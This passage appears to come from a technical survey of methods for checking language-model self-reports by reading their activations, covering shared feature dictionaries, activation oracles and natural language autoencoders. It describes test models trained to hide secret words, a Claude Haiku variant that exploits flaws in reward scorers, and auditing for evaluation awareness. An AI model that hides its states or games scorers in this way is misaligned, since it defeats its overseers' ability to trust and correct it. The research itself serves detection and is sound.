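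Qwen's part of the dictionary contained a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Strengthening it made the model produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it made the model answer more truthfully. Llama's part contained a feature for American exceptionalism. To check that each feature was specific to its model, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear alignment map and used it to transfer the feature's direction to the other model. Steering with the transferred directions had almost no effect. In a comparison of two other models, the researchers unexpectedly found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright.

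Most of the reserved features did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. In artificial data with known answers, the method recovered more of the concepts that belonged to only one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually raised more false alarms too. The features also varied across five runs with different random seeds or reserved shares. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four, while narrower features about topics such as Taiwan appeared in only two or three.

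SharedSAE seems to have far fewer features specific to one model. Ognev and colleagues found only 24 out of 32,768 (0.07%) that responded in one model and essentially never in the others, and 21 of those belonged to Gemma. Neither figure shows how many concepts are actually unique to a model, because SharedSAE rewards agreement, and Jiralerspong and Bricken chose the 5% themselves.

Even when a feature really is unique to one model, the other model may still have the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that Llama may represent alignment with the Communist Party even though it has no single direction that does what Qwen's does. A verifier could therefore interpret a reporter's statement about such a state but be unable to find the state. The dictionary might also approximate the state with nearby shared features, such as "China" or "politics", and the verifier would then confidently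 report the wrong concept.

### Checking a report about bread

Suppose the reporter says it is thinking of bread, and developers have already used the verifier to find the feature for bread in a dictionary shared by both models. They would first check that texts about bread activate the same feature in the reporter. Next they would take the reporter's activations from before it began to answer, because writing the word "bread" would probably activate the feature too. They would encode these activations with the reporter's encoder alone and compare the bread feature's score with its usual level in similar conversations.

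To decide what score is high enough, developers could inject a direction for bread into some conversations and leave others alone. The direction should come from outside the dictionary, for example from Lindsey's "Tell me about" prompts. If they injected the dictionary's own bread direction, they would mostly be testing whether its encoder can detect a direction from its own decoder.

If the feature is active, researchers can test whether the report depends on it by subtracting its contribution (its score times its direction) from the activation and asking the reporter again.

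So far the verifier has only helped to identify the feature, but its decoder can also turn the reporter's scores into verifier activations, which then pass through the verifier's remaining layers. Ognev and colleagues tried this with every pair of their models and measured how well the second model still predicted the next token. On a scale where 0 means using an average activation and 1 means leaving the model untouched, the pairs scored 0.94 on average, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 when a model used its own scores. These results are much better than those for models from different developers in the section on stitching, though the models here were joined about 85% of the way through the network. An early version of the shared dictionary at half depth reconstructed activations almost as well as separate dictionaries did, so the method may also work in the middle layers, where unreported states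 often appear.

Those experiments used ordinary text, and predicting the next word of a web page mostly requires information about the page. Capturing a state that the text doesn't mention is a harder test. Jiralerspong and Bricken came closer to that test by starting with a direction that made Llama sycophantic, which they had found without a dictionary. They selected the shared features whose directions in Llama were closest to it, then combined the same features' directions in Qwen. Steering Qwen with the combined direction made it sycophantic in much the same way. The shared features therefore preserved enough of the original direction to change behaviour, but this doesn't show that they could detect a weak or passing state.

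If no bread feature is active, the report may be false, but there are other possible reasons. The dictionary may never have learned a feature for bread. Differences between training runs suggest this can easily happen. It may have split bread among several features, as SharedSAE did with the word "United". The reporter may represent bread in its own way, or the bread feature may have been too weak to rank among the 128 that the dictionary keeps.

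Developers can test several of these explanations. If texts about bread don't activate the feature in the reporter either, its inactivity isn't evidence about whether the report is true. Developers can also look at the scores before the dictionary discards the weaker ones. When Ognev and colleagues did this for 66 features that seemed to belong to a single model, 41 turned out to be shared. Developers can also train a probe on what the dictionary fails to reconstruct, x − x̂, using conversations with and without planted bread. If the probe detects bread there, the dictionary is losing part of the state, and an inactive feature shouldn't be treated as evidence against the report.

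## Training a copy of a model to put its activations into words

A dictionary of features can only reveal concepts on its list. A verbalizer is a language model that describes an activation in ordinary words or answers questions about it, so it doesn't need a list of concepts. Most verbalizers so far do self-reading, meaning each is a modified copy of the model whose activations it reads.

### An activation in place of a word

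A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An activation from a later layer is a list of the same length, so researchers can run a model on some text, save one activation, and insert it into a second prompt where a word's embedding would normally go. They use the rest of the prompt to ask about the activation, for example "What is the name of the city?", and the model answers as if it had read a word.

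Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, put activations into words without any training. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that this assumes the same model produces and reads the activation. If the models differ, researchers must first fit an alignment map between them. Patchscopes usually inserts the activation at each layer of the reader in turn and counts a success if any answer contains the right word, which is a generous standard. The answers can also be plausible but wrong. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) cite evidence in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* that familiar word associations can override what the inserted activation contains.

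LatentQA fine-tuned a copy of a model to answer questions about the original model's activations. The activations came from generated conversations in which the assistant had an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. One question might be "What is the assistant's tone?", and the instruction determined the correct answer.

### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used more varied training to make a verbalizer that could answer questions unlike those it was trained on. Each prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question. The researchers add each activation to the residual stream at its placeholder after the verbalizer's second layer, using Zou and colleagues' injection formula with a strength of 1. Because the formula rescales whatever it adds, the verbalizer can read activations from different layers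 without adjustment.

The training data contained about a million examples. Some were LatentQA's questions about instructions, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle received activations from 1 to 20 neighbouring tokens and had to produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them. Any text can supply examples of this last kind without labelling.

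Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracle on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In the taboo test, 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B each helped the user guess a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, and the prompts didn't contain the word. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for reading the model's internals. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B secretly followed an encoded instruction, which the oracle identified 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool. Cleverly questioning the models, without reading their internals, still worked better than the oracle on one of the three tests.

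A 21% success rate means the oracle was wrong about four times in five, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often answers even when it has little information. One remedy is to ask it the same question repeatedly. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence on the taboo task. When the oracle answered in its own words, the best calibrated estimate was how often twenty sampled answers agreed. A verifier could therefore ignore answers that change between samples, though an oracle can also be consistently wrong.

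### Natural language autoencoders

Activation Oracles still need some training questions with known answers, but in May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that doesn't need them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses three copies of one model. The target stays unchanged and supplies an activation h. The verbalizer turns h into a written description z. The reconstructor reads z, without seeing h, and produces its own version of the activation, ĥ. The closer ĥ is to h, the better the description.

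The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which h replaces the embedding of a special token. The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one that h came from. It takes the description as input, and a small fitted layer turns its activation at the last token into ĥ.

An untrained copy writes nonsense when it receives an activation from a deep layer as if it were a word, so both copies first need preliminary training. Claude Opus 4.5 read texts that stopped at random points and described the four or five features most useful for predicting what came next. The verbalizer learned to write these descriptions from the target's activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions.

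The two copies then train together. The verbalizer writes descriptions of an activation, and each one earns the reward

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Reinforcement learning makes descriptions with high rewards more likely, while the reconstructor learns to predict h from the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text even though reconstruction kept improving.

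The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so a reconstructor that always produced h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start reached about 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training reached 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models. Even at 0.8, the descriptions leave out a fifth of the variance. A state that makes up 1% of the variance, like the one in the earlier CKA example, could easily be missing from the description, so a verifier shouldn't reject a report of bread just because the description doesn't mention bread.

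### How informative the descriptions are

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, accuracy when answering from descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations rose from 83% to 86%. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Another model that saw only the description picked the text's real continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. But as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, a model that read the original text would probably do well on such tests too.

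A more direct test is to change the description and see whether this affects the target. Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions at the line break suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote a description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the target's activation. The model then often rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead, but the steering worked only about half the time.

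Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tested whether descriptions could reveal a hidden motive. The test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about supposed flaws in the systems that score models during training, and had learned to exploit them, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. An AI auditor without access to the training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time when it could read the descriptions, and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

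### False details

The descriptions often contain details that aren't in the text. When the target read about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad claims about the subject were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim from a description also damaged reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

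Lek and colleagues split the released autoencoders' descriptions into separate claims and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of them. This probably overstates the error rate, because a description could correctly say that the model planned to write "rabbit" and the test would still count the claim as unsupported if the word wasn't yet in the text. Still, many of the errors are inventions. For a sentence about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

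The two groups disagree about what training does to these errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The reward doesn't depend on whether a claim is true, so an invented name could help if it leads the reconstructor toward the right activation, as "Ellzell" might because it shares several letters with the correct name, "Grizzell".

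The reward can also fail to encourage true statements. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the description correctly says that it is horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities. The reconstructor has to output one vector u of length 1, and its expected error is

2 − 2u·μ

Here μ is the average of the remaining possibilities. The average of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) is zero, so the error is 2 whatever the reconstructor outputs. The error would also be 2 with no description, so the verbalizer's description "horizontal" doesn't reduce it.

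Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. The description "horizontal" is now useful because it rules out vertical activations that might also fit the noisy copy. In three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

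### Identifying a state without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, October 2026) argues that a description can be false even when the activation can be reconstructed well from it. Good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to pick out the activation. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "Tuesday" whenever the target represented alarm, and the reconstructor learned to turn "Tuesday" into the alarm activation. The reconstruction would be perfect even though the description was false.

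The warm start and the penalty make such a private code less likely because they keep the verbalizer's output close to ordinary descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information doesn't seem to depend on exact wording. But these tests could miss a consistent mistake about meaning. If the verbalizer always wrote "Tuesday" when the activation represented another day, the French translation would say "mardi" and reconstruction could still succeed.

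Šekrst and Geld prefer tests that change the model's state and don't depend on the system that produced the explanation. In their example, taken from earlier research, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced the model's internal feature for Texas with one for California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the feature hadn't represented Texas, the swap probably wouldn't have had that effect.

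The edited descriptions come close to this standard, but Šekrst and Geld think they show less than they appear to. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions, which led to more odd answers. They concluded that the description had captured the model's belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld reply that the steering may have worked like a new instruction penalising even numbers. The state affects the choice, but it could be a belief, a stored copy of the instructions or a tendency toward certain outputs.

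They make a similar point about part of Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6, which used the descriptions to detect whether the model suspected it was being tested. A state that only reflected how artificial the prompt looked could have produced the same results.

How much this matters depends on the report. A verifier mainly needs to identify the state to check "I am thinking of bread", provided the verbalizer uses "bread" in its normal sense. For "I chose an even number because I wanted the reward", the verifier must also determine what the state does, which reconstruction can't establish.

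### Text inversion

A verbalizer can describe an activation correctly without learning anything about the model's own state, by recovering the input text from the activation and reasoning from that text. This is called text inversion, and it makes verbalizers hard to evaluate because many test questions can be answered from the input alone.

Li and colleagues examined a common test in which the verbalizer has to complete facts, such as the currency of the United States, from a model's activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, a LatentQA-style verbalizer was right 64% of the time and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also scored 64% when given only the text and the question. Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the input from the activations, and an ordinary copy of Llama answering from the reconstructed text again averaged 64%. The verbalizer may only have been recovering the input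 and answering from it, and the test can't show whether it did more.

They designed a harder test, PersonaQA, by fine-tuning models on biographies of invented people. The prompt contained only a person's name, so a verbalizer had to get facts such as the person's favourite food from the activations. When both the names and the facts were made up, LatentQA and Patchscopes scored zero on every question. Activation Oracles did somewhat better on Karvonen and colleagues' own version of the test, answering 35% of questions correctly for Claude Haiku 3.5 and about 14% for open models, where untrained copies answered 5%. Part of the difficulty may be that the activations don't contain the facts in a readable form, since even probes reached only about 25% in a related test.

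*Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes an experiment designed to rule out text inversion by keeping the text the same while changing the model's state. Qwen3 32B received maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary detail, and the experiment used neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared in its reasoning about both. The oracle saw only the activations for these phrases. It gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing information.

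The oracle's answers were also often too vague to check. In a separate set of tests, an AI judge rated 49% of them vague or generic. The oracle did better when the researchers steered the model slightly toward talking like a pirate. It detected the change at a strength where a language model reading the output did not. This result is encouraging for verifying self-reports, because a verifier would have to find something similar to a planted concept.

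In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) responded to these criticisms by training oracles on text the target had written and giving them activations from more layers. They also released a set of tests for comparing oracles. They describe the new oracles as much nicer to use but only marginally more capable.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of the question could shift scores by about ten percentage points. A question like "Is the model thinking about bread?" also suggests an answer. An autoencoder receives no such hint, so a spontaneous mention of bread is better evidence, provided that the autoencoder doesn't also mention bread in unrelated conversations.

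### Fine-tuned copies of the target

Companies often fine-tune their models, and training a new verbalizer for each version would be expensive. They could instead use the old verbalizer on the new version. If the fine-tuning was light, this is the mildest mismatch between a verbalizer and the model it is used on, because most of the weights are still nearly the same.

In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this with Anthropic's four released autoencoders. They used copies of each target model trained with other researchers' taboo method to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow", and left the verbalizers unchanged. The secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of token positions.

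This experiment also provides one of the best controls against text inversion. The researchers gave the three taboo versions of each model the same prompts, which contained none of the secret words. Descriptions of the activations on these prompts named the model's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time. Text inversion can't explain this difference, because all three versions received the same text. But these models had learned to build whole conversations around one word, so a passing thought could be much harder to detect.

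Reading every token is slow because the released verbalizers write about 130 tokens for each activation, so Torrielli and colleagues tried choosing which tokens to read by their position in the chat format. On three of four datasets, reading 5% of the tokens kept 96% of the success rate of reading them all. A verifier that read only one token would often miss the state.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) measured how well the same autoencoders reconstructed activations from 20 taboo versions of each model. The table shows the average change in FVE from the original model. The last column shows how far fine-tuning moved the activations on taboo prompts, where 1 is about the typical distance between activations on different neutral prompts in the original model.

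| Model | Change in FVE, neutral prompts | Change in FVE, taboo prompts | Median shift, taboo prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.09 | +0.10 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.05 | −0.02 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.08 | −0.31 | 0.72 |

Reconstruction became much worse only for Llama, and it worsened most on the prompts that brought out the model's new behaviour. This is a problem for verification because those conversations most need checking. But the descriptions in Torrielli and colleagues' experiment still included the secret words of Llama's taboo versions, so a particular state may be readable even when reconstruction is poorer.

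Heavier retraining can make the verbalizer unusable. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found this with the original autoencoder on Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which comes from the same base model as Qwen2.5 7B but was trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. Because a shared base model doesn't guarantee that a verbalizer will work, developers should test it on planted states after each major round of training.

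When the original model is available, a verbalizer can also read the difference between the two models' activations on the same text:

Δ = h_fine-tuned − h_original

Subtracting removes much of what the models share, including information about the text. For most of the taboo versions, descriptions of this difference revealed the secret word, even with neutral prompts. A few words were misleading, though. For example, the verbalizer often mentioned "book" whatever the secret was, so its success with the model hiding "book" is weak evidence that it detected the secret. Further training on such differences raised the share of descriptions in which Qwen's verbalizer named the secret word from 9% to 36% for models it hadn't trained on.

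### A reader with the reporter's own weights

Self-reading avoids most of the problem of different coordinates, because the verbalizer starts with weights that already work with the reporter's activations. It also gives the verifier some independence, because the verbalizer sees the activation but not the conversation, so a user's leading question can affect it only through the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder may describe a state honestly when the target would lie, because the autoencoder's training rewards complete descriptions.

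But the two models also share what they know, so the verbalizer can fill gaps with its own knowledge. Li and colleagues showed this by teaching a verbalizer facts about invented people that the target had never learned. When the target read one of the names, the verbalizer should have found no facts to report. Yet the LatentQA-style verbalizer's answers matched the taught facts on 12% to 45% of questions, depending on the subject, and Patchscopes' answers matched on 24% to 50%.

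The oracle tests on Qwen3 found a similar problem with politically sensitive topics. Qwen3's weights contain information about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, but the model often refuses to discuss them or makes false statements about them. Its oracle could detect when the model was withholding information, but an ordinary copy of Qwen3 did about as well from the transcript. On some topics, the oracle revealed more when the researchers gave it no activations. The oracle's training had apparently weakened the censorship it inherited from Qwen3, so its answers showed what Qwen3's weights contained, but not necessarily what Qwen3 was representing at the time.

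This complicates the result with the hidden motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built that autoencoder from the misaligned model, so the verbalizer started with that model's knowledge of the supposed flaws in the scoring systems. When it linked a chocolate recipe to those flaws, it might have read the link from the activation, or read only "chocolate" and supplied the rest. Either would help an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but only the first would support a report that the model was thinking about the scoring systems when it wrote the recipe.

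A copy may share the reporter's blind spots too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model can't put some of its states into words, such as the trigger for a behaviour secretly trained into it. A verbalizer made from the same model might have the same difficulty. Fine-tuning can also add blind spots. In *When activation oracles learn not to read*, oracles failed to name the concept they had been fine-tuned on, and were usually confident in their wrong answers. An ordinary oracle could still recover the concept, and a probe could find it inside the failing oracles.

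Developers can check for borrowed knowledge by running the verbalizer with no activation, and again with an activation from an unrelated conversation. If it mentions bread as often in those runs as it does with the reporter's activation, its description isn't evidence that the reporter was thinking of bread.

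## Having a different model read the activations

A verbalizer copied from the reporter inherits the reporter's knowledge and perhaps its blind spots. A verbalizer built from a different model would be a more independent check, but it would have to interpret activations in a coordinate system different from its own. Two studies have directly compared self-reading with cross-reading. One found a large advantage for self-reading, and the other found hardly any.

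### Describing another model's features

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether a model trained to explain its own computations does better than a different model with the same training. They fine-tuned models to answer three kinds of question about a target model: what a feature responds to, what swapping one of the target's activations for another would do, and what removing a hint from its prompt would do. The target stays fixed, so even the "self" answers come from a second model, which is a fine-tuned copy of the target.

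For the question about features, the target was Llama-3.1-8B. The training examples were directions from a sparse autoencoder, each with a published description of the texts that activate it. The verbalizer received a direction v in place of a word's embedding and learned to write the description. Verbalizers built from 8-billion-parameter Llama models could take v unchanged. Those built from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B received Πv, where Π is a matrix that starts out random and is trained with the rest of the verbalizer. Each of the target's layers has its own Π.

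The researchers tested the verbalizers on held-out features and on two kinds of vector that were not in the training data. The first kind was full activations from ordinary web text. The second was the difference between the activations for two sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of".

An AI judge compared the descriptions of held-out features with the published ones. Nobody has published descriptions of full activations, so these needed another score. A separate model read the verbalizer's description and predicted how strongly the activation hₜ at each token of some other text would line up with v. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real values:

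score = corr(hₜ·v, prediction for token t)

The table gives all scores out of 100.

| Verbalizer | Features (judge) | Features (correlation) | Full activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target's copy) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat version | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
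| Llama-3.1-70B, random Π | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, fitted Π | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour lookup | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no training | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

Qwen came fairly close to Llama on held-out features, but its score on full activations was less than half of Llama's. The two correlation columns show that moving from features to full activations raised Llama's score slightly and halved Qwen's. Qwen had learned to describe the kind of vector it trained on but had not learned to read Llama's activations in general. That would be a serious weakness in a verifier, because the state behind a self-report is part of a full activation.

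The lookup finds the training feature whose direction best matches the new vector and repeats that feature's description. It scored 38.9 on full activations, so a verifier would have done better with this simple method than with a fine-tuned Qwen or the best 70-billion-parameter verbalizer. Llama with no training also beat both, although the researchers inserted each vector at five strengths and kept the best of the five descriptions.

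The judge's scores probably understate how good all the trained verbalizers were. When the researchers examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored as zero, they attributed only about 27 of the zeros to the verbalizer and more than 40 to the published description.

### Fitting the input map first

Qwen might simply be worse at explaining things. But Llama-3.1-70B is a more capable model than the target and comes from the same family, and with a random Π it scored only 12.6 on full activations. So the researchers gave it a better start. Before training it on any descriptions, they fitted Π on web text to turn the target's activations into the 70-billion-parameter model's own:

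minimise the average of ‖h_verbalizer − Π h_target‖

Fitting the map raised the score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8 and the judge's score on features from 63.9 to 74.1. The model and the descriptions it learned from stayed the same, so neither greater ability nor special self-knowledge can explain the improvement. The gains closed more than half of the gap to the target's own copy on full activations and about four-fifths of it on features.

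The fitted map was also rather rough. Li, Guo and colleagues measured how closely the target's activations aligned with each verbalizer's own on the same text. Alignment was 97% for Llama-3-8B but only 21% for the 70-billion-parameter model after fitting. For Qwen it was 0.1%, about what unrelated coordinates would give. They did not report a fitted map for Qwen, so its 21.1 reflects cross-reading without separate alignment training and may be far below what Qwen could do.

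Whether the verbalizer is the same model as the target doesn't seem to matter much in itself. Llama-3-8B, an earlier release than the target, described the target's features and activations as well as the target's own copy did. With Gemma 2 9B as the target, its chat version got a judge's score of 57.1 as a verbalizer, compared with 43.5 for its own copy and 34.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, which was barely above the lookup. The best verbalizers had nearly the same coordinates as the target, and among those, general skill at following instructions could matter more than being an exact copy.

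A mismatch in coordinates also means that training takes more labelled examples. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the training set, Llama reached 71% of its final score from the judge and 89% of its final score on full activations. Qwen reached 35% and 46% of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's. A developer with few labelled examples would therefore lose more than the final scores suggest by choosing a different model.

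### Predicting the effect of a change

For the question about swapped activations, the researchers ran the target model on a sentence about Paris, replaced the activations at one token with those from a matching sentence about Rome, and recorded whether its answer changed and to what. A copy of the target and a different model each learned to predict the result from the sentence and the inserted activation. With Qwen3-8B as the target, the copy of Qwen was exactly right 64.0% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 54.1%. With Llama as the target, the copy of Llama was exactly right 48.6% of the time and Qwen 41.7%.

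The copies keep much of this advantage even without seeing the activations. Qwen's copy, trained without the inserted activation, still scored 59.9%, well above Llama with the activation. Llama's copy scored 45.2% without the activation, which also beat Qwen with it. The copies probably did well because they already behave like their targets and can work out much of what the targets would say.

This is clearer still for hints. The target was given a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the trained model had to predict what the target would answer without the hint. The trained model received only text, not activations, so different coordinates can't explain a gap between models. With Qwen as the target, its own copy was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama. With Llama as the target, the gap was much smaller, at 63.8% for its own copy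 and 56.7% for Qwen. A copy of the target can find the answer by attempting the question without the hint, much like the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues proposed.

Hints are a narrow test, because the experimenters already know which part of the prompt to ask about. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent find odd behaviour in models' replies to real prompts, then edit the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b". Models trained to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour did much better than untrained ones, even on prompts from a new source and on hints, but the researchers don't claim that this depends on privileged access.

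They also gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading the target's activations: an Activation Oracle, a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder. None helped it predict the effects of prompt edits better than it could from the transcript alone. The tools' outputs often mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases where an edit changed the behaviour. If a reporter says that a hint changed its answer, running the reporter again without the hint is still a much better check than having any model read its activations.

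### One verbalizer for several models

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) gives a much more favourable picture of cross-reading. In its system, one model, the verbalizer (usually Qwen3-4B), reads the activations of several others. Each source model needs its own adapter, a small network that turns one activation h into several vectors, z₁ to zₙ, which the verbalizer receives in place of words. In the prompt, these vectors are followed by a question about the activation.

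Training has two stages. In the first, the verbalizer stays unchanged while the adapter learns to make it reproduce the source text up to the token where h came from. If the tokens of that text are t₀ to tᵢ, the adapter minimises

loss = −average of log p(tⱼ | z₁, …, zₙ, t₀, …, tⱼ₋₁)

The first stage uses about 469,000 short texts. The second stage trains the adapter and a small add-on inside the verbalizer together on about 951,000 questions and answers, with questions such as "What was this person's profession?" The verbalizer never receives the text itself.

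Adding another source model can take less training. In adapter-only transfer, the researchers freeze the add-on they trained with one source model and train only a new adapter. Each adapter works for only one layer of one model, so a verifier that reads ten layers would still need ten adapters.

The table compares verbalizers reading Llama-3.1-8B's activations. ROUGE-L measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the same order, and BERTScore measures similarity of meaning.

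| Verbalizer | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (self-reading) | 0.286 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-4B, adapter-only transfer | 0.257 | 0.346 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.283 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.296 | 0.388 |

Self-reading scored 0.012 higher than Qwen3-4B on ROUGE-L, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.022. The interval for BERTScore reached zero. When the source was Gemma 3 4B, which is about the same size as the shared verbalizer, neither score differed clearly, and the differences were in opposite directions. The researchers call self-reading and cross-reading "largely comparable".

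Qwen3-4B is half the size of Llama, which complicates the comparison for Llama. Qwen3-8B read Llama's activations nearly as well as Llama did, and Qwen3-14B scored slightly higher than Llama. The researchers didn't test whether Qwen3-14B's lead could be due to chance, but it suggests that a developer could make up for the loss from translation by choosing a stronger verbalizer. A weaker verbalizer may also be good enough. Using a 4-billion-parameter verbalizer for a 12-billion-parameter source cut the second stage of training from 26.5 to 11.6 GPU-hours per pass through the data, with only a slightly higher error.

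### What those scores leave out

All the questions in this study are about the input, which is at most 64 tokens long, and the first stage trains the adapter to reconstruct the input text from activations. Nothing in the training rewards the adapter for keeping information that isn't in the text. If someone injected the concept "bread" into a model reading a weather report, an adapter that had learned this task perfectly would ignore the injected concept and reproduce the report.

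The answers were also often wrong in detail. Two AI judges compared samples of answers with the source text. On questions about facts, they found the topic at least partly right in 64% to 70% of answers, but the details at least partly right in only 24% to 30%. For example, when a text reported that Syria had withdrawn security forces from parts of Lebanon, the verbalizer wrote that Lebanese forces were moving into a refugee camp. If both kinds of verbalizer get most details wrong, similar average scores are weak evidence that cross-reading loses nothing.

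Some of the score doesn't come from the activation. With the adapter's output removed, the fine-tuned verbalizer still achieved much of the complete system's score on questions about tone or category, presumably because it had learned what such answers usually look like. It was much worse at facts and summaries, so the complete system must have relied on the activation for those.

The verbalizer also needed training on each type of question. In a smaller experiment, a version trained on classification and summaries had a BERTScore of 0.143 on questions about facts, compared with 0.361 when its training included such questions. Questions about a model's own state, such as "Is it uncertain?", would be another new type, so a developer couldn't assume that a verbalizer that answers questions about biographies well would also answer these well.

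### Why the two studies disagree

The studies tested cross-reading on different tasks. Li, Guo and colleagues trained verbalizers on isolated directions and then tested them on full activations. Qwen failed this test, but its disadvantage was only about six points on the features it had trained to describe. The *Universal Activation Verbalizer* used full activations and the same types of question in both training and testing. So part of the disagreement is about how well a verbalizer handles a new kind of input, which the second study hardly tests across models.

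The two studies also differ greatly in the amount of alignment training. In the first, Qwen's Π started out random and was trained only on descriptions of features. In the second, the adapters were first trained on hundreds of thousands of texts, and removing that stage made the answers worse. This agrees with the result for Llama-3.1-70B when it started with a fitted map.

The adapters are also much larger. Qwen's Π has about 17 million parameters for each layer and produces a single vector. The default adapter in the second study has about 241 million, isn't restricted to linear maps, and spreads the activation over several vectors. Larger adapters didn't always do better, though, since one with more than a billion parameters had the highest error among the simpler adapters tested.

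As with stitching, a powerful adapter may compute the answer itself, so that the second model only phrases it in fluent English. The developers would then have trained little more than a complex probe.

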